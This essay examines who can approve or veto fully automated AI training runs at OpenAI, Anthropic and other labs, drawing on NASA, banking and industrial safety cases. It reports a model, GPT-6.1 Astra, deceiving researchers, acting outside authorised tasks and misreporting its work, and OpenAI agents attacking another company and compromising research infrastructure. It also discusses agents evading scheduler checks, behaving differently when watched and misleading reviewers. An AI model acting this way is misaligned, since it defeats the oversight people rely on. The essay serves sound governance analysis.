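When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its business became a public benefit corporation and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% of the business. The foundation's control doesn't depend on the size of that stake, because it has a separate right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Not For Private Gain pointed out in November 2025 that the foundation's right to remove directors is not exclusive. Someone else could therefore dismiss a director the foundation wanted to keep,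 although only the foundation could choose the replacement.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, could have challenged the restructuring but let it go ahead on conditions, some of which appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The condition that matters most to an approver is that OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, when making safety and security decisions. If the directors refused an automated training run on safety grounds, investors would find it hard to argue that they had given too little weight to the lost revenue.

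Other conditions protect the foundation. According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, it must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before agreeing to any restriction of its governance rights, and they may go to court if OpenAI breaks the terms. Investors can therefore no longer get the foundation's powers reduced within a few days. The 2023 crisis was over in less than a quarter of the notice period, but the rule wouldn't have kept the old directors in place, because it protects the foundation's powers and not the people who exercise them.

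The main weakness is that the foundation and the company have largely had the same directors. If eight people sit on both boards, the foundation's power to replace the company's directors mostly lets those eight replace themselves. One critic, Weissman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. But she also said of directors who serve on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

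According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware required that within a year at least two of the foundation's directors, including the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, be people who do not serve on the company's board. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. In September 2026, a few weeks before the deadline, the foundation added Paul Christiano, a well-known AI alignment researcher. Christiano attends the company's board as an observer without a vote, so he learns what the company's directors learn, which is useful because he may later have to overrule them. But two people are only a small part of a board, and they would need to persuade colleagues who also run the business.

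### Whether the safety committee can stop a training run

OpenAI created the SSC in May 2024 with Altman as a member. He left that September, when OpenAI turned it into an independent oversight committee under Kolter with the power to delay a release. The 2025 agreements placed the committee in the foundation and strengthened its powers. According to Stokel-Walker's summary, it can now order the company to change how it handles safety, "up to and including" blocking a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

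A power over releases might never apply to a fully automated run, because the resulting model could stay inside the company.

One can reasonably argue that the committee's authority reaches further. The Inquirer reported that it also has the power "to oversee and review" the development of OpenAI's technology. Development clearly includes training, and requiring a named person to authorise every large run is surely a safety procedure. On this argument, the SSC could impose that requirement immediately, and OpenAI would have to comply.

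Management could answer that "up to and including" describes an upper limit. Under the agreement, halting a release is the most drastic measure, and stopping a run after weeks of computing might be more drastic. Nobody has tested this. The committee probably has a stronger claim to authority if it sets conditions before a run starts than if it orders a halt halfway through. OpenAI could remove the doubt by adding one sentence to the Preparedness Framework, which it is already rewriting.

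Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) quotes a law professor, Bartlett, who expected the SSC to have a "pretty active role" but considered its eventual membership an open question. The foundation's board chooses the SSC's members. A board majority that disliked the SSC's refusals could replace its members without changing its powers, and the 21-day notice might not apply.

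### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic tried to solve the same problem with a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five seats for people with no financial interest in the company. The trust holds Class T shares, which have no claim on profits and exist only to elect directors. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it planned to gradually increase the number of directors the trust could elect (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). The trust can now elect and remove four of the seven directors.

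The trustees are fairly secure. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, they serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit, and the existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote. They must tell a committee of Anthropic's board in advance, but the committee has no vote. Anthropic's executives picked the first trustees, however. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' involvement could help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

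The trust's majority of four out of seven board seats is less solid than it looks. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, examines the company's charter as it stood in early October. One of the trust's four directors had resigned in May, and the trust had not yet chosen a replacement. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. The charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties, so he would have decided the matter if the six had split evenly over an automated training run. Zinner adds that the new charter requires additional approval for one of the trust's four seats, so the trust may be able to fill only three of them on its own.

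The trustees also cannot refuse a run themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a run, they would have to find out about it, persuade or replace their directors, and wait for the board to meet and overrule the chief executive. Anthropic must notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Requiring similar notice before any fully automated run would at least let the trustees begin this process before the run starts.

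It is also uncertain whether the trustees would want to. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health organisation. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That is a fair description, though a trust that chooses directors may need judgement about people more than knowledge of alignment tests. The lack of specialists would matter much more if Anthropic asked the trustees to approve training runs themselves.

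### The founders' share

Just before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it issued one new share, Class F, to a company owned by its seven co-founders. That share has no claim on profits, but it carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, however many other shares exist. The founders can therefore win these votes even if every other shareholder opposes them.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that unless most of the co-founders agree, the share's votes follow the public's, so four of the seven can direct them. The share lapses if the number of founders at the company stays below three for 90 days. With exactly three left, it seems two people could control more than half the vote.

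The general vote elects only the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose, so the founders cannot appoint a majority of the board alone. However, Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. The employees will get their own special share, Class E, which carries a vote only on certain matters.

Since the trust began in 2023, Anthropic has allowed large enough majorities of shareholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The company said the arrangement was an experiment and might need correcting. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, another LessWrong post, raised the concern that this gave investors too much power over the trust. The concern was hard to check because Anthropic had not published the trust agreement. As recently as October, loops could find no override in the company's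 charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement.

The risk of outside investors using the override has since shrunk. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic, but their shares have no vote on general matters. The people who can now overrule the trust mostly work at the company. This protects well against a hostile buyer but does little for an approver who refuses a training run, because the founders include the chief executive and the employees include the researchers who asked for the run. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive and nearly all its staff joined forces against the directors and won, and the same alliance at Anthropic could win by a vote.

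An approver shouldn't have to rely on the goodwill of the people it refuses, even if Anthropic's insiders might use this power well. Several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and many employees joined for the same reason, so a proposal to strip the trust of its powers might embarrass them more than it would the staff of an ordinary company. An override also protects against a trust that goes wrong, since the trustees choose their own successors and outsiders have no other way to correct them.

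The balance of power will shift again when the founders leave and their share lapses. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board will then divide into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms. Shareholders could normally replace only about a third of the board each year, so it would take longer to gain control of the board or to fix a bad one.

Investors without votes can also put pressure on a board, as Microsoft did with OpenAI's in 2023. Zinner reports that Anthropic has about $70.7 billion of contractual commitments falling due in the 12 months from the end of September, and that suppliers' contracts govern when it can draw some of its financing. There is no sign that any supplier has used its rights under those contracts to influence a decision. The roughly $117 billion that Anthropic kept from the share sale gives its board more freedom to say no than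 OpenAI's had, because delaying a training run wouldn't soon leave the company short of cash.

### Companies with one controlling owner

At some companies, one shareholder has enough votes to replace the board. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. Under Delaware's default rules, a holder of a majority of votes can remove directors without giving a reason, and can do so in writing without calling a meeting. If Meta's charter keeps those defaults, Zuckerberg could remove a board the day after it refused an automated run he wanted. The directors know this, so they would probably never refuse.

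xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, also has outsized voting power there through a special class of shares. A safety officer at xAI who wanted to block a run would have to appeal to directors of a rocket company whose chief executive is also the main sponsor of its AI. Google DeepMind is a unit of a much larger company too. Its safety councils belong to management, and any of their decisions can be reversed higher up in Google or its parent, Alphabet, where the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held most of the votes.

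Nasdaq calls a company "controlled" when one holder has more than half the votes for directors, and exempts it from some rules on board independence. Anthropic qualifies because of its trust, and has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that nominates directors. The trust is meant to keep the board independent of management, but it has also let a senior manager help choose part of the board.

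Concentrated control has an advantage for safety, because a founder with most of the votes can quickly turn down a profitable training run without fearing a shareholder revolt. Zuckerberg could impose a stricter approval rule on Meta than any dispersed group of investors would accept, but the rule would last only as long as he wanted it to. At a company like this, the board's approval is useful as advice and as a record of who knew what, but outsiders should treat the controlling owner as the real approver.

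### Testing an approver's security

Anyone proposing an approver should ask who can dismiss it, cut its funds, or change its mandate, and how fast each can happen. The table covers these points for the bodies discussed here, except for funding, which is harder to trace from outside.

| Approver | Who can dismiss its members | Who can change its mandate | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SSC | The foundation's board | The foundation's board, within its agreements with the attorneys general | One meeting for members; at least 21 days to restrict the foundation's rights |
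| Anthropic's board | The trust for four seats, the founders in effect for three | The founders, for most matters that go to a shareholder vote | Unclear |
| Anthropic's trust | Fellow trustees, by not renewing a term | Founders and employees together | Up to a year for a trustee; unclear for the mandate |
| Meta's board | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg | Possibly a day |
| A Google DeepMind council | Google's management | Google's management | As soon as management decides |

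The approver's funding deserves as much attention as the power to dismiss it, because a budget cut attracts less notice. A committee that loses its technical adviser or its computing budget can still vote, but it has to rely on management's account of the training run. The company should fix the approver's budget at least a year ahead and let the approver disclose any cut publicly.

How quickly an approver can be replaced matters most when a decision is pending. Suppose an approver refuses a run on a Friday, the day of the week OpenAI's board acted, and someone who wants the run can install a different approver by the following Wednesday. The refusal may then delay the run by only five days. Slower removal helps, but a body that nobody can remove is also dangerous, since it could approve reckless runs as easily as refuse safe ones.

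A company can get most of the benefit without making anyone permanent. It can allow the approver to be dismissed at any time but keep a refusal in force for a fixed period, say 60 days, even if someone else takes over. The new approver would then have to read the old one's reasons and answer them in writing before approving the same run. Replacing a stubborn approver would no longer be a quick way to get a run started, so the people who wanted it would have more reason to address the objection.

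## Giving a safety team the power to refuse

Directors and trustees mostly learn about a training run from other people, while safety staff test the models, read the logs and often know which parts of a plan worry the researchers. But safety staff work for the chief executive, who may badly want the run to go ahead, so their knowledge may have little effect unless they can refuse to approve it.

### Four kinds of refusal

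Suppose the head of safety thinks next month's fully automated run is dangerous and the chief executive disagrees. The company could have given the head of safety any of four powers.

The weakest power a safety team can have is to advise. The chief executive can read its objection and start the run anyway, as OpenAI's leadership is allowed to do with the recommendations of its Safety Advisory Group. Advice still helps, because it leaves a record that would embarrass a chief executive who turned out to be wrong.

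A stronger power is to delay the run. The head of safety can hold it for a fixed time, say 14 days, and the chief executive has to answer the objection in writing before going ahead. Britain's House of Lords can similarly delay most bills for about a year but cannot veto them. A delay helps most when the people proposing a run are in a hurry and have overlooked something. It does little to restrain a chief executive who understands the objection and rejects it, though it gives the directors time to find out and step in.

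If the head of safety has a veto that the board can lift, the run cannot start until the head of safety consents or the directors vote to overrule the refusal. To get a refusal overruled, the chief executive has to persuade directors, who are not subordinates, at a meeting where the head of safety also speaks. Only the board should be able to lift the veto, because if the chief executive could do it alone, the head of safety would only be giving advice.

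The last kind is a veto that nobody inside the company can lift. European medicines law creates something close to this. A pharmacist or scientist known as a Qualified Person must certify each batch before the manufacturer can sell it, and no manager can sign instead. The manufacturer can replace the Qualified Person but must always have one. An AI company would need a law, a charter provision or a contract with an outside body to get the same effect, since directors can repeal their own resolutions. The drawback is that nobody could correct a mistaken refusal, so one stubborn or badly informed person could stop the company's main project indefinitely.

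For most disagreements about safety, a delay is probably enough. But approval is the last human decision a fully automated run needs, so there may be no later chance to reconsider a neglected objection. That favours giving the safety team a veto that only the board can lift. OpenAI's September guidelines may already provide one for frontier reinforcement learning runs, if the chief executive cannot overrule it.

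### What a second approval is worth

A veto means that a plan needs at least two people's consent. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) models how such a requirement affects an organisation's mistakes, assuming that everyone who judges projects sometimes accepts bad ones and rejects good ones. It compares a hierarchy, where a project needs approval from each level in turn, with a polyarchy, where any one of several people can approve it alone. The hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones.

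As a hypothetical example, suppose each reviewer approves 90% of safe plans and 20% of unsafe ones. If the company requires two approvals and the reviewers' mistakes are independent, 4% of unsafe plans pass (0.2 × 0.2) instead of 20%. But only 81% of safe plans pass (0.9 × 0.9), so the company blocks 19% of its safe plans, compared with 10% under a single reviewer.

| Rule | Unsafe plans passed | Safe plans blocked |
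|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20% | 10% |
| Either of two can approve | 36% | 1% |
| Both of two must approve | 4% | 19% |
| All three of three must approve | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| Any two of three must approve | 10.4% | 2.8% |

A majority vote among three reviewers does better than a single reviewer on both measures. Sah and Stiglitz extended their analysis to committees like this in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988). But a majority vote doesn't give the head of safety a veto, because the other two members can outvote them. Under OpenAI's guidelines, any of three senior people can block a run, which corresponds to the fourth row.

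The value of the second approval depends on how many plans are unsafe. If 10 in every 100 are, the second reviewer stops 1.6 more unsafe plans and blocks about 8 more safe ones, which is worthwhile if letting an unsafe run through is more than five times as bad as blocking a safe one. If only one plan in 100 is unsafe, letting an unsafe run through has to be about 56 times as bad. A company would be foolish to require two approvals for every small experiment, but letting an unsafe frontier run go ahead unattended could plausibly be that bad.

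All of this assumes that the reviewers make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that their mistakes on unsafe plans have a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The chance that both pass an unsafe plan is then

0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.04 + 0.08 = 12%.

When one reviewer misses the problem, the other now misses it too 60% of the time, instead of 20%. The second approval therefore reduces the share of unsafe plans that pass by only 8 percentage points, instead of 16. If the reviewers' mistakes on safe plans are still independent, the company blocks as many safe plans as before.

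### Why reviewers make the same mistakes

The most obvious reason two reviewers might make the same mistake is that they rely on the same data. If the head of research and the head of safety read the same evaluation report, and the evaluators missed a hidden flaw, both will probably miss it too. With automated training, the model itself may cause the shared mistake. An agent that helped to write the tests, run them and summarise the results could mislead every reviewer at once.

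Reviewers also influence one another. Engineers can in theory build a reliable circuit out of unreliable switches by using enough of them. Sah (1991) argued in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* that organisations can't do the same, partly because communication between people is also fallible. It distorts information and can lead to what Sah called "mutual contamination". For example, a head of safety who hears the chief scientist praise a plan before reviewing it will read it differently. Reviewers can reduce this by writing down their judgements before they discuss them.

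Pay gives two reviewers the same reason to approve a training run. If both own shares whose value depends on the next model, they lose money when the run is delayed. They may also report to the same chief executive, whom a delay would disappoint. These pressures can sway even honest reviewers, because the evidence about a new model is usually ambiguous and it is easy to give a plan the benefit of the doubt.

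OpenAI's reporting lines show how hard it is to avoid all of this. According to the company's statement in Constantin, the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. One advantage is that a single person sees all the evidence and clearly answers for it. But three specialists who report to the same person are less independent than three separate reviewers, and a company should not count them as such.

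### The launch of Challenger

The launch of the space shuttle Challenger is a well-documented case of an overridden safety objection. On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the next morning would be unusually cold. They feared that the rubber O-rings in the boosters' joints would seal too slowly in the cold to hold back the burning gas. In a conference call with NASA that evening, they recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch.

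NASA's managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, who were responsible for the boosters, objected strongly. One said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's people then left the call to talk among themselves. Jerry Mason, the most senior executive there, told the vice-president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four executives voted to launch without giving the engineers a vote. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

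Thiokol had something like a veto, but it belonged to the company's managers, and the engineers could only advise them. Thiokol's executives weren't independent of Marshall's managers either, since NASA was one of Thiokol's most important customers and was unhappy with its first answer. Both organisations formally approved the launch, but Thiokol did so only after NASA had persuaded it to change its answer.

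The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the senior officials who decided to launch did not know about the written recommendation against it, or about the engineers' "continuing opposition" after their managers reversed it. The commission thought it highly unlikely that these officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, notes that this interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident since.

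The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers had mostly followed the rules, and that both they and the engineers had gradually come to accept damage to the O-rings as normal. The commission's history of the joint partly supports this. In its account, managers at NASA and Thiokol first overlooked the flaw, then did not repair it once they knew about it, and finally decided that the risk was low enough to keep flying. If Vaughan is right, a safety officer with a veto might well have approved the earlier flights, and would have had to break with years of precedent to refuse the Challenger launch.

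The engineers also felt that they had to prove the launch would fail, when normally the people who wanted to launch had to show that it was safe. The engineers couldn't prove it would fail. An AI safety team would be in the same position if it had to demonstrate that a model was hiding something before it could block a run. A veto is much more useful if the team can refuse because the evidence of safety is too weak.

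### What NASA changed after Columbia

In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven people. A piece of foam had struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found NASA's safety culture struggling to maintain what was left of a once robust programme. The Board had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation, unlike the weak one the Challenger commission had described.

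The main organisational remedy in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) was an independent authority responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and all waivers of them. According to Spaceflight Now, only this authority could grant waivers, and it would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly so that the shuttle's managers could not cut its budget. Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, told Warwick, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

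NASA set up the authority in its chief engineer's office. According to a report published by SpaceRef, the group that reviewed NASA's preparations to fly again was satisfied with this because it took technical requirements out of the direct control of the shuttle's managers. Some reviewers were more critical, and thought the shortcomings of NASA's leaders had made the return to flight slower and more expensive than necessary. NASA later spread the authority among engineering, safety and medical staff at its centres.

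The new system was tested in June 2006. Before a flight of the shuttle Discovery, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recorded a "no-go" because they thought foam might come off again. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. The two officials accepted this because the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged, and Discovery flew safely. The safe flight doesn't prove that Griffin was right, since a risky launch usually succeeds. But Griffin knew who disagreed and why, unlike the officials who launched Challenger. The crew also had a fallback, and a company that overrules its head of safety on an automated training run should be able to name one too.

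Two accidents and one successful flight can't show how often a power to refuse prevents disasters. Banks offer a larger sample.

### Risk officers in the 2008 financial crisis

Many banks have a chief risk officer, who checks whether profitable activities could ruin the bank. The job resembles that of a head of safety. The 2008 crisis let researchers compare banks whose risk officers had high standing with banks whose risk officers had low standing.

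Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of the strength of risk management at just over 70 large American bank holding companies. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among its five best-paid people and was paid a lot relative to the chief executive. During the financial crisis, banks that had scored high beforehand had fewer bad loans, less exposure to extreme losses and better returns. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year tended to be followed by less exposure to extreme losses in the next.

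Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better stock returns and return on equity during the crisis than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Ordinary measures of good governance, such as board independence, mostly made no difference or were associated with worse results, so even an independent board apparently needed someone to inform it about the risks.

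Both studies are observational. A cautious bank may give its risk officer more status and also make fewer bad loans, in which case promoting the risk officer at a reckless bank might achieve little. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to correct for this statistically, but without random assignment they couldn't rule it out. The studies also measured risk officers' standing and reporting lines rather than formal veto power.

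*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) found that large American banks that appointed chief risk officers went on to hold more of the new, risky derivatives. The paper suggests that other managers felt less need for restraint once someone else was responsible for risk, and that the risk officers focused more on getting the best return for a given risk than on avoiding risk.

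These results don't necessarily conflict, because Pernell and colleagues examined what happened when banks created the job, while the two earlier studies mostly compared stronger and weaker versions of it. Appointing someone without much power may be worse than appointing no one if it reassures everyone else. This is a reason for an AI company to have its head of safety report to the board, and a reason against announcing a head of safety whose objections the chief executive can ignore.

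### OpenAI's promise of computing power

A safety team also needs the resources to do its work. In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to use over four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

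Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never kept the promise and that its leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Part of the problem was that staff weren't sure what the promise meant. Spread evenly over four years, the promised share would have been only about 5% a year.

Superalignment was a research team with no power to approve or refuse other people's runs, but a head of safety who depends on the chief executive for chips could also be left without enough. If an independent test of a new model needs a few hundred chips for a week, and the product teams have all of them, the head of safety has to approve or refuse without evidence. Under a stronger version of the promise, no new frontier run could have started until the safety team had received its share. The team could then have enforced the promise itself,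 without having to complain in public.

### The GPT-4 test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint deployment safety board that was supposed to approve major releases before they reached the public. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India that used an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had not waited for the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed that some results had come from an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

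OpenAI's directors learned of the breach by accident. Hagey (2025), in *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI*, reported that an employee stopped one of them in the hallway after a six-hour board meeting and asked about the breach, which nobody had mentioned in the meeting. Hagey also reported that at around that time Altman had claimed the safety board had approved three changes to GPT-4, when it had approved only one.

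As far as the public record shows, the test did little harm, but the joint board never got the chance to use its right to refuse. Microsoft had the model and the servers, so it could start without asking. A veto over training could be bypassed in the same way if researchers could launch a run on the company's chips without the veto holder's consent.

### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

The most recent refusal looks more encouraging. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had reportedly tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers during internal tests (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Jain said that it had done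 worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One measured whether it stayed within its authorised tasks, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done.

The decision had drawbacks for OpenAI. The journalist Jackson (2026) pointed out in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that it came a day before the company's annual developer event, and that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models.

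Neither Ray nor Jackson identifies who stopped the release, and both describe it as OpenAI's decision. Jain, the head of safety, explained the decision but did not necessarily make it. Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates decides whether to release a model or hold it back. Formally, then, the decision was Altman's or a designee's, unless the directors intervened. Jain could have been the designee, or could have advised Altman, who agreed. The public record establishes that OpenAI's own leadership was responsible, but not which person made the choice.

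The difference matters for the next case. If Jain could have blocked the release over Altman's objection, OpenAI has a working veto. If Altman took Jain's advice in September, he might not take it next time. The episode shows that OpenAI will give up a release when its leaders are worried enough, but not what happens when the head of safety is worried and the chief executive isn't.

The decision also applied to a release, not to training. Jackson reported that OpenAI planned to keep using the same base model to build later versions of GPT-6. A closer parallel to refusing an automated run came in August, when OpenAI paused its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). But that pause came after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company,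 and a veto over automated training would have to work before anything had gone wrong.

### Keeping the veto holder informed

People may tell a head of safety less once that person can stop their work. Researchers who expect a refusal could leave the safety team out of early discussions, describe a new run as an extension of an old one, or choose the most flattering tests. The Federal Aviation Administration had a similar problem when it wanted American pilots to report their own mistakes. Pilots were reluctant to confide in an agency that could punish them, so the FAA had NASA run the reporting system from 1976.

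An AI company could do something similar by letting staff report worries in confidence to someone who has no power over their training runs. That person could pass on the worries without naming who raised them. This works less well in a small team, where everyone can guess who complained, and a serious report would still have to reach the veto holder quickly.

The head of safety should also be able to read the plans, logs and test results without asking the research team for them. The company can build the veto into its computing cluster, so that the scheduler rejects any large run without a valid approval from the safety team. This would make a repeat of the India test much harder, but the check could still be bypassed. The scheduler's administrator probably works for an executive who wants the run, and agents might be able to get round the check, since OpenAI's agents compromised its research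 infrastructure in July. Even if it couldn't be bypassed, the check would only confirm that the head of safety had approved the run, not that the plan had described it honestly.

### Capture and over-caution

A veto holder can come to see things the way the researchers do. They are colleagues and often friends, and the holder may hope to work with them on the next project. Owning shares in the company makes this more likely. The usual remedies are for the board to appoint the head of safety for a fixed term, set their pay independently of launches and the share price, and allow dismissal only by a board vote.

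These measures would help, but they cannot make someone an outsider. Few people understand frontier training well enough to hold the veto, and most of them have worked at the companies that do it. Many already own shares. Bringing in someone from elsewhere every few years would help counter the gradual acceptance that Vaughan described at NASA. But a newcomer takes months to learn what normal training looks like and is easier to mislead during that time.

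The opposite danger is that the head of safety refuses too often. People will remember who approved a run that ended in disaster, but few will notice if a safe run is refused. This gives the head of safety a personal reason to refuse whenever the evidence is unclear, as it usually is with new models. Too many refusals can also make the company less safe if they delay research into better safeguards or if staff stop taking refusals seriously.

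If the head of safety refuses a run, they should have to give written reasons and say what evidence would change the decision. They should also have a deadline, perhaps a week for a run that resembles an earlier one. If the deadline passes without a decision, the request should go to the board rather than count as approved. Otherwise, anyone could get a run through by swamping the safety team with paperwork.

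The company could also check some refusals afterwards by doing the same run with people approving every stage. If nothing alarming happened in most cases, the head of safety was probably too strict. The test wouldn't be conclusive, because agents may behave differently when people are checking their work. The company would also need many refusals to see a pattern, and it might have only a handful of fully automated frontier runs to learn from.

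### When everyone has signed

When several people must approve a plan, each can assume somebody else checked the difficult part. The head of research assumes safety would have objected, while the head of safety assumes research understands its own system. This is close to what Pernell and colleagues think happened at banks. The calculation for joint approval would then underestimate how many unsafe plans get through, since a reviewer who relies on a colleague will pass more than 20% of them.

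A company can reduce this by asking each person to sign a different statement. The head of research could certify that the plan lists everything the agents will be able to reach and change. The head of safety could certify that the tests would probably have caught a dangerous model, and name the kinds of failure they would have missed. Neither could point to the other's signature after an accident. The head of research should also stay responsible for the outcome of the run, whoever else agreed to it. Otherwise, a veto gives the people who know the system best a reason to leave safety to someone else.

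Dividing the work this way can leave gaps between the statements. If the agents find a way to reach something the plan doesn't list, the head of safety's tests may not have covered it either, even if both statements were honest. Someone has to look for these gaps, and the person who writes OpenAI's dissent report is well placed to do so, as long as the head of research doesn't decide that person's next promotion.

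## Setting the limits, the expiry and the power to stop

The people who sign a plan for automated training approve the run as it is planned that day. Once it starts, agents adjust settings, abandon failed experiments and try ideas that nobody had thought of when the plan was signed, so a month later the run may be very different from the one they approved.

The size of the difference depends on the speed of research. At double the old pace, a 60-day run covers 120 days' worth of progress, and the amount of research labour could much more than double. Cotra compares Anthropic's researchers to people in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. That rate is a very uncertain estimate, but if agents worked at it, a single approval for a 60-day run would cover about 600 days' worth of work and choices.

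Hazardous industries handle a slower version of this problem with a permit to work. Before anyone repairs a pump on an oil platform, a supervisor signs a form that lists the job, the equipment and the precautions. The form usually expires at the end of the shift. The system fails if the permit no longer matches the state of the work. On July 6, 1988, a crew on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea took a safety valve off a pump and didn't finish the job that day. The night shift, unaware that the valve was missing, started the pump. Gas escaped and exploded, and the disaster killed 167 people.

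An approval for automated training should also be in writing, with limits and an end date, and the company should require a new one when the work changes.

### What Anthropic and Apollo Research have proposed

Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it is considering human approval for certain research decisions. This is not a promise, but the company has given a good reason to make one. In a passage Zinner quotes from its November 10 filing, Anthropic warned that it might lose visibility into some processes, which could become "difficult for any individual or group of humans to understand and control".

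Anthropic's RSP includes a related goal called "eyes on everything". The company plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by staff or models, and training that departs from the public document describing how Claude should behave. An approver could use such logs to check whether a run had stayed within its limits. But the logs would not stop a run, and if AI reads them, the approver is relying on one model to report accurately on another.

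*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, proposes a fuller scheme for all internal use of highly advanced AI, including automated research. It was published by Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers. An internal team would test each model before staff could use it, set the technical restrictions and write a report. A separate board would then decide whether the company could use the model, and would write a policy on who could use it and for what. Stix and colleagues prefer a board of outside experts, who have fewer conflicts of interest. They concede that this may not help if someone else can overrule or disband the board, and cite OpenAI's old board as an example.

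The scheme ties permission to a purpose, so approval to use a model for security research would not automatically let it train a successor. It also treats AI systems as users that need their own permissions. Monitoring would follow, but the board would make its main decision before a model's first use. A long automated run needs further decisions while it is under way.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) has since made a similar point, arguing that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development.

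### What to write down

The approval should begin with the purpose of the training, so that everyone can recognize when the work has gone off course. The purpose should be specific, because "Improve our next model" permits almost anything. If it is instead "Train one successor that is better at long programming tasks", a reviewer has grounds to ask why the agents have spent a week on persuasion.

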